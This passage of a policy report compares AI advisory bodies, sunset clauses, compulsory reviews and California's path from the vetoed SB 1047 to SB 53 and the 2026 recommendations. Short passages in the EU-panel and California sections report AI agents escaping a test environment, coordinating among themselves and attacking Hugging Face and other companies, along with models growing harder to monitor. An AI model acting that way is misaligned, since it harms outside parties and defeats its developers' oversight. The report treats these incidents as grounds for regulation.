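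Research on Britain gives the suspicion more support. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied when British governments responded to a crisis by appointing an inquiry (*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, 2010). Media attention, the risk of blame and the government's popularity helped explain the choice, as one would expect if ministers were partly protecting themselves.

A commission can change policy even if the government at first opposed creating it. President George W. Bush initially opposed an independent commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that Congress then created could compel witnesses to testify, and it published a unanimous report in July 2004. By December, Congress had reorganised the US intelligence agencies largely as the commission recommended. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) found that national security commissions tend to have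 more effect when governments set them up in response to a crisis. Crises also create demand for reform, so the resulting changes cannot be attributed entirely to the commissions. Governments also sometimes reject the advice of commissions formed after a crisis. President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after the urban riots of 1967, then largely ignored its recommendations.

Follow-up seems to matter at least as much as the government's reason for requesting a report. In *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017), Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries since 1990. The members of the 11 September commission followed up on their own report, raising private money after their mandate ended and publicly grading the government on each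 recommendation.

### Ethics boards at Google and Axon

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition, but they had no authority over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

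Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The company told members about products it was still developing, and the board could publish its conclusions. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. Its chief executive also thought the technology was not ready, so the company may have given up little by following the advice.

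Axon's advisory board spent about a year on a proposal to let a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers, and in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against. Shortly afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools, a much bigger plan than the one its board had just rejected. Board members objected in public and Axon paused the project within days, but nine of them still resigned.

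Public criticism from its own advisers embarrassed Axon, whereas their private vote had not. But a member can resign only once. Axon replaced the board with a different advisory council, and in December 2025, after the company had held back from facial recognition for about six years, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with the technology.

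Neither company gave its advisers a say in who ran it. Anthropic has tried to go further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors.

### US federal bodies on AI

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has a firmer legal basis than any company board. FedScoop traces it to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The committee advises the president on issues from competitiveness to legal rights, but nobody has to follow its advice or explain why they rejected it.

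The committee reports that its first annual report contained 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House (NAIAC, 2024). One request was for AI leadership in every federal department, and in October 2023 an executive order required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Others had asked for much the same thing, so the order is weak evidence of the committee's influence.

On 28 January 2025, eight days into the new administration, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee approved a draft report with ten priorities, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The committee hoped to open a conversation with the new officials. By July, its page on the website of NIST, the standards agency that supports it, listed no upcoming meetings. The law still requires the Secretary of Commerce to maintain the committee, and PolicyRisk's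 *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* shows that requirement in the US Code as of April 2026.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board lacked even that protection. The department created it in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. *DHS Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (Thropp, 2024) lists more than 20 members, mostly senior figures from technology and infrastructure companies, with the department's own secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, as chair. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia had seats.

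In November 2024 the board helped the department write a framework that divides responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. All of these responsibilities are voluntary, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Such a framework could lead companies to adopt practices they would otherwise have skipped, but the board had little time to find out whether this one did.

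On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. In a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers but called the abrupt dismissal shortsighted. The department then abolished the AI board with effect from 7 March, less than eleven months after creating it. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) gives no reason except that ending the board and seven other bodies was in the department's best interest.

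### The EU's forum and scientific panel

The EU's two expert bodies on AI are much newer. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The advisory forum brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, and has no power to send alerts. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected two co-chairs, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. It is too early to say whether anyone will act on the forum's advice.

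The scientific panel has more formal power than any of the AI bodies above, because its qualified alerts can lead the European Commission to investigate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start drafting an alert on their own initiative. Once a majority has approved it, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has a complete alert. If it decides to act, three panel members advise on the measures; otherwise, it closes the alert.

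Several details weaken this power. The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses to request information from a company, but not when it closes an alert. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently have to write an alert unpaid. When the Commission obtains company documents at the panel's request, only the member in charge of the task and the contributors can see them. Most members voting on an alert might therefore have to rely on a few colleagues' account of the most important evidence.

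The panel also has safeguards that the Homeland Security board lacked. Its members cannot work for a provider of AI models and must publish their interests. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions unless they contain trade secrets or would harm the EU's strategic interests. Three members can ask for a public hearing.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full powers to investigate. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until the following June, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

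Once the AI Office had its powers, it acted without waiting for the panel. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control and whether developers can still monitor what their models do. It then contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk mentions that the Commission also asked both companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

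This suggests influence but, as with the FDA's votes, doesn't prove it, because the AI Office's staff were following the same incidents and might have asked the same questions anyway. The European Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no qualified alert, so the panel appears not to have used its main power yet.

### Which powers go with influence

| Body | Access to non-public evidence | Must anyone respond to its advice? | Clearest effect |
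|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Yes | Yes, the FDA must record the reasons for its decision | Narrower approval of vaccine boosters in 2021 |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Yes | Yes, some experiments needed its review and NIH approval | Experiments banned, delayed or moved to safer laboratories |
| Axon's ethics board | Yes, at the company's discretion | No | Pause of the Taser drone project in 2022 |
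| NAIAC | Little | No | None clear |
| Homeland Security AI board | Through its members' own companies | No | None clear |
| EU scientific panel | If the AI Office agrees | Partly | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

Advisory bodies had the strongest effects where a developer needed permission to proceed and the authority granting it had asked for their advice. A drug company cannot sell an unapproved drug while an advisory committee deliberates, and a scientist with an NIH grant could not start certain experiments before a review. Under the EU's system, a company can normally release its model without waiting for the panel, so the panel has to use an alert to persuade the AI Office to intervene, often after the release.

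Publication seems to help most when the decision-maker has a reputation to protect and the advisers criticise a specific plan. Axon backed down within days under public criticism, whereas NAIAC published dozens of recommendations that its audience could safely ignore. The UN's scientific panel will also publish its findings, but it cannot demand information from companies. Access to information matters because outsiders cannot object to a product they don't know about.

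A duty to respond looks weaker than its supporters might hope. The FDA bypassed its committees more and more often, even though it had to explain why. A short, standard explanation probably takes an agency very little effort.

Six bodies are too few to separate the effects of these powers, and governments do not assign the powers at random. They tend to give real powers to advisers on subjects where they already intend to act, so that intention may explain both the powers and the results. The FDA studies include hundreds of votes, but all come from one agency that can refuse to approve a product. For AI, the most informative event would be a qualified alert about a model that the AI Office had not planned to investigate.

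## Do sunset clauses and compulsory reviews change the rules they cover?

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, whereas an advisory report has no effect if they ignore it. The law's supporters therefore have to find the votes for renewal, and may have to accept changes to get them. American states have put expiry dates on their agencies for fifty years, and Congress has put them on several well-known laws, so there is a long record of what happens when the date arrives.

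### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Under it, a regulatory agency would close on a set date unless the legislature, after a review, passed a bill to keep it. By 1982, 36 states had some version of sunset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws, found in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) that a third of the states that had passed one had already acted to cover more agencies.

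Other states soon lost interest in sunset reviews. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979 (*Summary of Sunset Legislation*, The Book of the States). In a 1990 survey cited in Underhill and Ayres's *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Richard Kearney found that 12 states had stopped their reviews. The reasons included the money and time the reviews took, intensive lobbying, little interest from citizens and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015) counts only five states that repealed their laws and three that never had one. The counts of 12 and five probably differ because a state can stop its reviews without repealing the law that requires them.

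Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, from various years between 2005 and 2014. In 104 of them, or 21%, the state let the board or law expire. Ohio accounts for 79 of those, because it reviews hundreds of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%, and four of the 11 states eliminated nothing.

Changes short of abolition seem more common, though nobody has counted them well. In what Baugus and Bose call an unscientific sample of 15 reports, seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without them, two in abolition and one in a postponed decision. Some changes were large. Maryland, for example, closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave the work to a committee under the state nursing board.

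Baugus and Bose concluded that legislators mainly use sunset reviews to bargain with the governor, who runs the agencies from day to day. They also found some signs of what they had first suspected, that legislators used the threat of closure to attract donations and favours from the regulated professions. Legislators can believably threaten to close one board, whereas cutting off an entire department's budget is too drastic a threat to be believed. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that under the threat of sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". Texas once let its dental board lapse when the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

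### What Texas says it saved

Texas has the best-known programme. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. 42 agencies and programmes were abolished outright, and another 54 were abolished but had their work transferred or merged. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. The commission puts the total benefit at $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission since 1985.

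These savings are mostly forecasts. According to an earlier fact sheet from the Sunset Commission, they come from fiscal notes, which are estimates of what a bill will cost or save, made before it takes effect. In 2025 the commission expected net savings of about $135 million over five years. Its staff attributed more than $147 million to a single requirement that Texas prisons place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. If the prisons don't do this, the whole net saving disappears. The totals also include savings from reforms that the legislature might have passed without a deadline.

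In the same year, Texas legislators abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill. They used another bill to move the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department and to adopt many of the reviewers' recommendations. The expiry date gave them a chance to replace the regulator while keeping both activities regulated.

Some supporters of smaller government dislike the system. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that because renewal bills "must pass", interest groups use them to expand what agencies do.

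### Do sunset laws save money or raise growth?

Jonathan Waller's 2009 doctoral thesis at Clemson University, as summarised by Baugus and Bose, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Baugus and Bose suggest that wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt sunset laws, and that their spending then fell to about the level of other states. This would explain why there is so little evidence of a benefit even if the laws did reduce waste.

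A much more favourable study appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the data deposit for that study, describes two methods applied to state economies from 1963 to 2021. The first compares growth in states that adopted sunset laws with growth in states that had not, and assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. The second, called synthetic control, combines several other states into an artificial comparison state that resembles the adopting state before it changed its law, then compares the two afterwards.

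The first method gave very large effects. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that output per person rose by about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years, while the data deposit gives 59.8%, or $14,000. Quandt acknowledges that the effect is meaningfully smaller when states without a good match are excluded, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects. The second method gave a robust result only for Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person.

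A gain of 27% is hard to believe for laws that mostly made legislators review licensing boards and small agencies. By 1982 only 14 states had no sunset law, so the later comparisons depend on how a few states happened to grow. Tennessee's law is unusually strict. Since 1991, new agency rules there have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. But one success among several states could easily have another cause, such as the huge Saturn car factory that General Motors opened in Tennessee in 1990.

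The researchers also have an interest in the answer. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy and promotes the paper in its *New Research* as the most rigorous test so far. Jones works at Vulcan Technologies, which sells governments AI software for analysing regulations. Baugus and Bose published through the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which generally favours free markets, but they were more cautious. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but the case that sunset laws increase growth is weak. There is better evidence that they give legislators more say over agencies, although much of it comes from legislators.

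### Guns and surveillance

Congress has used expiry dates more selectively than the states. Three of its best-known examples have between them produced lapses, reforms and plain extensions:

| Law | Deadline | What Congress did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | September 2004 | Let it lapse | The ban ended |
| Section 215 | March 2006 | Renewed it | Recipients of orders could challenge them in court |
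| Section 215 | 2009 to 2011 | Renewed it several times | Nothing |
| Section 215 | June 2015 | Renewed it a day after it lapsed | Bulk collection of phone records ended |
| Section 215 | March 2020 | Let it lapse | The power ended for most new investigations |
| Section 702 | December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Nothing |
| Section 702 | January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | The FBI needed a court order in a few criminal cases |
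| Section 702 | April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Tighter rules for FBI searches, but more companies covered |
| Section 702 | June 2026 | Let it lapse | Collection continued under existing court orders |

For ten years, the 1994 assault weapons ban stopped the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Senators then rejected the bill after the National Rifle Association turned against it. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote. Because the ban would lapse without renewal, opponents could end it by preventing a vote in one chamber, even without a majority against it.

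The law had required a study of its effects on crime, but research could not determine them in time. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who led a 2004 assessment for the Justice Department's research arm, thought any effect on gun violence would probably be small, and possibly too small to measure. He also warned that it was too early for a firm verdict. The ban exempted guns and magazines that people already owned, and millions of those magazines were still in circulation.

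Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators obtain business records with an order from a secret court. In May 2006, two months after Congress had renewed the section with new safeguards, the court approved its use to collect the phone records of most Americans in bulk. The public and many legislators did not know this, so Congress could not debate the section's main use when it voted on renewals up to 2011.

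Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the next deadline came in 2015, Senate leaders tried and failed to extend the law unchanged. It lapsed for a day before Congress passed a version that ended the bulk programme. A federal appeals court had also just ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, so the deadline was not the only cause of the change. Still, this is the strongest example here of a sunset clause changing a rule, because the deadline forced a vote when legislators finally knew what they were voting on.

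The power lapsed again in March 2020, when only the House had passed a renewal bill. The Senate passed a different version in May, and the chambers never reconciled the two. Investigators could still use the power in cases that had begun before the lapse, but for new cases they mostly had to return to a narrower law from before 2001.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, including their messages to and from Americans. In April 2026 Congress could agree only on a ten-day extension. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described lawmakers of both parties holding out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant.

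Congress moved the deadline again, to 12 June. A week before that date, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House then failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for a recess. The dispute was partly about privacy, but Democrats also objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, which CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) says complicated the renewal.

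The lapse had little immediate effect on surveillance. A court approves the collection once a year, and each approval remains valid for its full term even if the law behind it expires (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Companies still had to hand over communications, although some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the orders. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, so the old system continues by default for nine months after the lapse.

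Those months included an election in which Democrats won both chambers. Supporters of Section 702 then planned to renew it before the new members took their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". He was probably right, and the result of a sunset depends heavily on who holds office when the vote takes place. Campaigners for a warrant rule gained more from the delay than from 18 years of scheduled renewals.

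### Reviews without an expiry date

Under most compulsory reviews, a rule stays in force unless someone acts to change it. Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, rules that have a significant effect on many small businesses, and to decide whether to keep, amend or withdraw them. If an agency misses a review, the rule remains in force. The Act doesn't define "significant" precisely, so agencies have a lot of freedom to decide which rules they must review.

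The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined reviews at nine agencies from 2001 to 2006. Frazier notes that the agencies had analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. The GAO reported in 2007 that reviews required by law, such as those under section 610, most often ended with no change, while agencies changed rules more often after reviews they had chosen to do.

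A second GAO report, from 2014, seems to show the opposite. It covered reviews by 22 agencies under President Obama, and about 90% of those reviews led the agency to revise, clarify or remove some text. Frazier infers that as many as 90% of rules may need reform, and that statutes probably do too. This goes too far, because Obama had asked agencies to pick the rules most in need of attention, and "clarifying" a text can be a very small change. Together, the two reports suggest that reviews work best when officials already suspect a problem and want to fix it, in which case the legal duty may add little.

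In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US health department tried to give section 610 more force. It issued a regulation under which most of its rules would expire if officials did not assess them in time. Local governments and health groups sued, arguing that people could lose rules they relied on because of a missed deadline. The Biden administration postponed the regulation and withdrew it in 2022 before any rule had expired.

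Britain tried something similar on a larger scale in 2022, when the government introduced a bill under which thousands of laws inherited from the EU would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. In May 2023 it dropped the automatic expiry and instead listed about 600 laws to repeal. With so many laws due to expire at once, the officials reviewing them had little time for improvements. Kemi Badenoch, the minister in charge, said officials had concentrated on preserving laws to avoid legal risk, at the expense of meaningful reform.

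Britain's ordinary system is less strict. Since 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business have normally had to include a duty to review them within five years. In this *post-implementation review*, they must assess whether the regulation has met its objectives and whether a less burdensome one could meet them. But ministers can leave out this duty if they explain why it would be inappropriate, and the regulation usually stays in force even if the review is late. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the quality of these reviews, has complained that departments fail to produce many of them on time.

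The EU also relies on review clauses. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2018 that the European Commission's system for evaluating existing laws was well established but incomplete, partly because the EU institutions had no common definition of a review clause. Under the GDPR, a typical case, the Commission had to report on the regulation by 25 May 2020 and every four years after that. The first report came a month late and the second two months late, and the Commission did not propose rewriting the regulation in either.

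The GDPR reviews had some effect. The first identified weak cooperation between national regulators, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law to speed up cross-border cases. The Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself in 2025, but as part of a political campaign to reduce the burden of EU rules on business, not because a review was due. The AI Act has similar review clauses.

### Expiry dates in AI law

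Utah is one of the few places where an AI law has already approached its sunset date. In 2025 the legislature postponed that date to July 2027, and in the same session it passed a separate bill that narrowed the law's main duty. The original version required people in licensed professions to disclose prominently whenever a client was dealing with generative AI. They now have to do so only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving health data or medical advice. Other businesses must disclose their use of AI only if a customer clearly asks.

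The approaching deadline may have encouraged Utah's legislators to look at the law again, but they could have narrowed it at any time. This review loosened the law by making it easier for companies to comply. The legislature meets in regular session for only 45 days early each year, so the session of January to March 2027 is the last regular one before the new deadline.

Congress has also considered a ban on state AI rules that would itself expire. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate tied a version of the ban to federal broadband money, and two senators agreed to shorten it to five years, but their deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Later that year Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill,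 which supporters of Section 702 also wanted to use in 2026.

A pause on state AI rules would have given companies that opposed regulation little reason to accept a national standard for most of its length, although supporters said it would give Congress time to write one. While the pause lasted, the alternative to any federal proposal would have been almost no AI-specific rules. Companies would have faced the return of up to 50 different sets of state rules only as the end approached. A two-year pause would bring that pressure much sooner, though Congress could extend it.

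The 2017 tax cuts give a reason to doubt that the pause would have ended on time. Republicans set many of the provisions to expire after 2025, which lowered the law's official cost. Underhill and Ayres cite critics who predicted that Congress would renew the cuts, and it did so in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the pause.

### Who benefits from an expiry date?

The strongest argument against putting sunset clauses in AI rules is that they help the rules' wealthy opponents. A company can hire lobbyists for every renewal, while the people a rule protects are scattered and may have stopped paying attention. Underhill and Ayres also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who argues that legislators can extract concessions from interest groups that fear losing a favourable law. The expiry of the assault weapons ban fits the concern about wealthy opponents. Section 702 fits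 it less well, because the supporters who failed to renew it in June 2026 included the powerful intelligence agencies. An expiry date helps whoever can block a vote, which a rule's wealthy opponents can often, but not always, do.

Supporters of sunsets reply that the alternative may be no law at all. The House approved the ten-year assault weapons ban in 1994 by only 216 votes to 214, so losing one or two members who wanted a time limit could have defeated it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, goes further and argues that temporary laws should be the normal choice in some areas of policy.

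Evidence that sunset clauses help bills pass is mixed. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and estimated that a sunset clause raised the chance of passage by 60% on average, but by only about 20% for the bills that actually had one. Because legislators may add sunsets to bills that are in trouble, Fagan and Bilgel needed a factor that affected the choice of a sunset but not the bill's prospects, and they used the number of children the legislator had. Family size might be related to a politician's priorities or seniority, so the estimates are shaky.

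Underhill and Ayres ran a cleaner test, though on the public rather than legislators. In autumn 2019 they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some versions of the law had no sunset, some had an ordinary one, and some would expire depending on the results of an evaluation. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Votes in Congress also depend on bargaining, not just on members' first reaction to a text, so a sunset could still change a few decisive votes.

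If legislators need an expiry date to pass an AI rule, they can make an accidental lapse less damaging. In Colorado, an expiring agency continues to regulate for a one-year wind-up period if the legislature does nothing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. Advisory committees have no wind-up period and end on their expiry date. A similar period for an AI rule would let legislators correct a missed deadline before developers dropped their safeguards, although Section 702 suggests that it would also make the deadline easier to miss.

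Frazier proposes that universities' AI law centres help set the criteria for renewal in advance and act as independent evaluators. Underhill and Ayres suggest going further, with laws that expire unless an evaluation shows that they worked. The assault weapons ban would have failed that test because the evidence was inconclusive after ten years. If laws instead ended only when an evaluation showed that they had failed, the ban would have continued. The choice of default would matter even more for a rule meant to prevent rare AI disasters, since a few years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the rule was the reason.

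## When has consultation led to AI law, and when has it postponed it?

Governments often consult before any rule exists to renew or review. They ask experts, companies and the public what a law should contain, and companies continue under the existing rules until the consultation ends. California, Colorado, the United Kingdom and the US federal government have all done this with AI since 2023. California enacted a law a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one. Colorado passed a law first, argued about it for two years and replaced it before it took effect. The UK government promised a bill in July 2024 but had not introduced it by May 2026. The US federal government has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies.

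### How California turned a veto into a law

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that mainly covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required a yearly independent audit from January 2026 and let the Attorney General see the unredacted results.

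OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly.

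Newsom then turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment. It was easy to suspect a delaying tactic, because the group had no legal deadline, nobody had to act on its findings, and Li, who had founded an AI company, had publicly criticised SB 1047.

The group nevertheless worked quickly and had a draft by March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft said lawmakers should consider making companies disclose risks, arranging for independent evaluation of models and protecting whistleblowers, and should assess whether the state needed a system for learning about harmful models. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed in June, nine months after the veto. Its warning that powerful AI could cause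 "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", quoted in *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, was a reason to act.

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July he added rules based on the experts' recommendations. The Assembly's analysis described the amended bill as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

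SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law protects employees who report certain risks, and the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to the California Legislature's summary of the act, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which limits what the public can see.

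The bill became weaker in the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The July version let the Attorney General revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation and included independent audits from 2030 (California State Assembly, 2025), but the final bill contained neither provision. According to a second Assembly analysis, from September, the sponsors had changed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

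The lawmakers cite the expert report in the findings at the start of the act, and the July amendments follow it closely, so the advice clearly shaped the text. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, without it. The report seems to have led to a version that Newsom would sign and given him some political cover for signing it. For anyone who thought SB 1047 was badly designed, the year of consultation was worthwhile. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly answer that they had lost the audits, the shutdown duty and the power to block a dangerous release.

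Lawmakers wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Ziosi and colleagues also see the law as a first step, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### Why the vetoed ideas came back

Pressure for more legislation came sooner than that, and from the largest companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies.

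On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) put four proposals to them:

- independent evaluators working inside the large developers' laboratories
- independent checks of the safety documents that companies already have to file
- a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with regular tests to confirm that it works
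- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report

The last of these indicates a gap in SB 53. The act covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but a model can break into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone. Newsom asked in his order for a definition that would include the recent incidents.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that some of these measures, including the kill switch, came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Newsom now had four expert advisers: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House official. The state published its 85-page report on 18 November, two months after the order.

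The recommendations go further than SB 1047 in several respects. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also describes a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

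| Idea | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes one before training | Large developers publish one | State sets minimum standards |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | At every stage, by licensed auditors |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No duty | Developer must prove it can, and the state can order it |
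| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 48 hours |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | No specific limit | Companies disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The shutdown order is a last resort that would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This partly answers the usual objection to a kill switch, that officials might turn off a product people rely on before they understand the problem. Officials would still have to judge quickly whether a company's own response was good enough.

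The advisers also tried to correct a weakness in the audits that SB 1047 would have required. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, and an auditor that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid the most awkward findings. The advisers recommended that the state license auditors, be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, the evaluation group that examined Anthropic, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

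Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it left the legislature to decide who would select and pay the auditors. He also described it as "banning" recursive self-improvement, whereas Newsom's office describes an authority to cap it. Depending on where a legislature set the cap, it could have no effect on companies or amount to a ban. Bullock's comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions chosen by Newsom's office, so they don't indicate how much opposition the proposals will meet.

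The companies may not oppose all of this. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation through its chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 group before joining the company. His move does not discredit the earlier report, but a state that wants independent advice should expect that people who advise it on regulating an industry may later work in that industry.

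### What the two years cost

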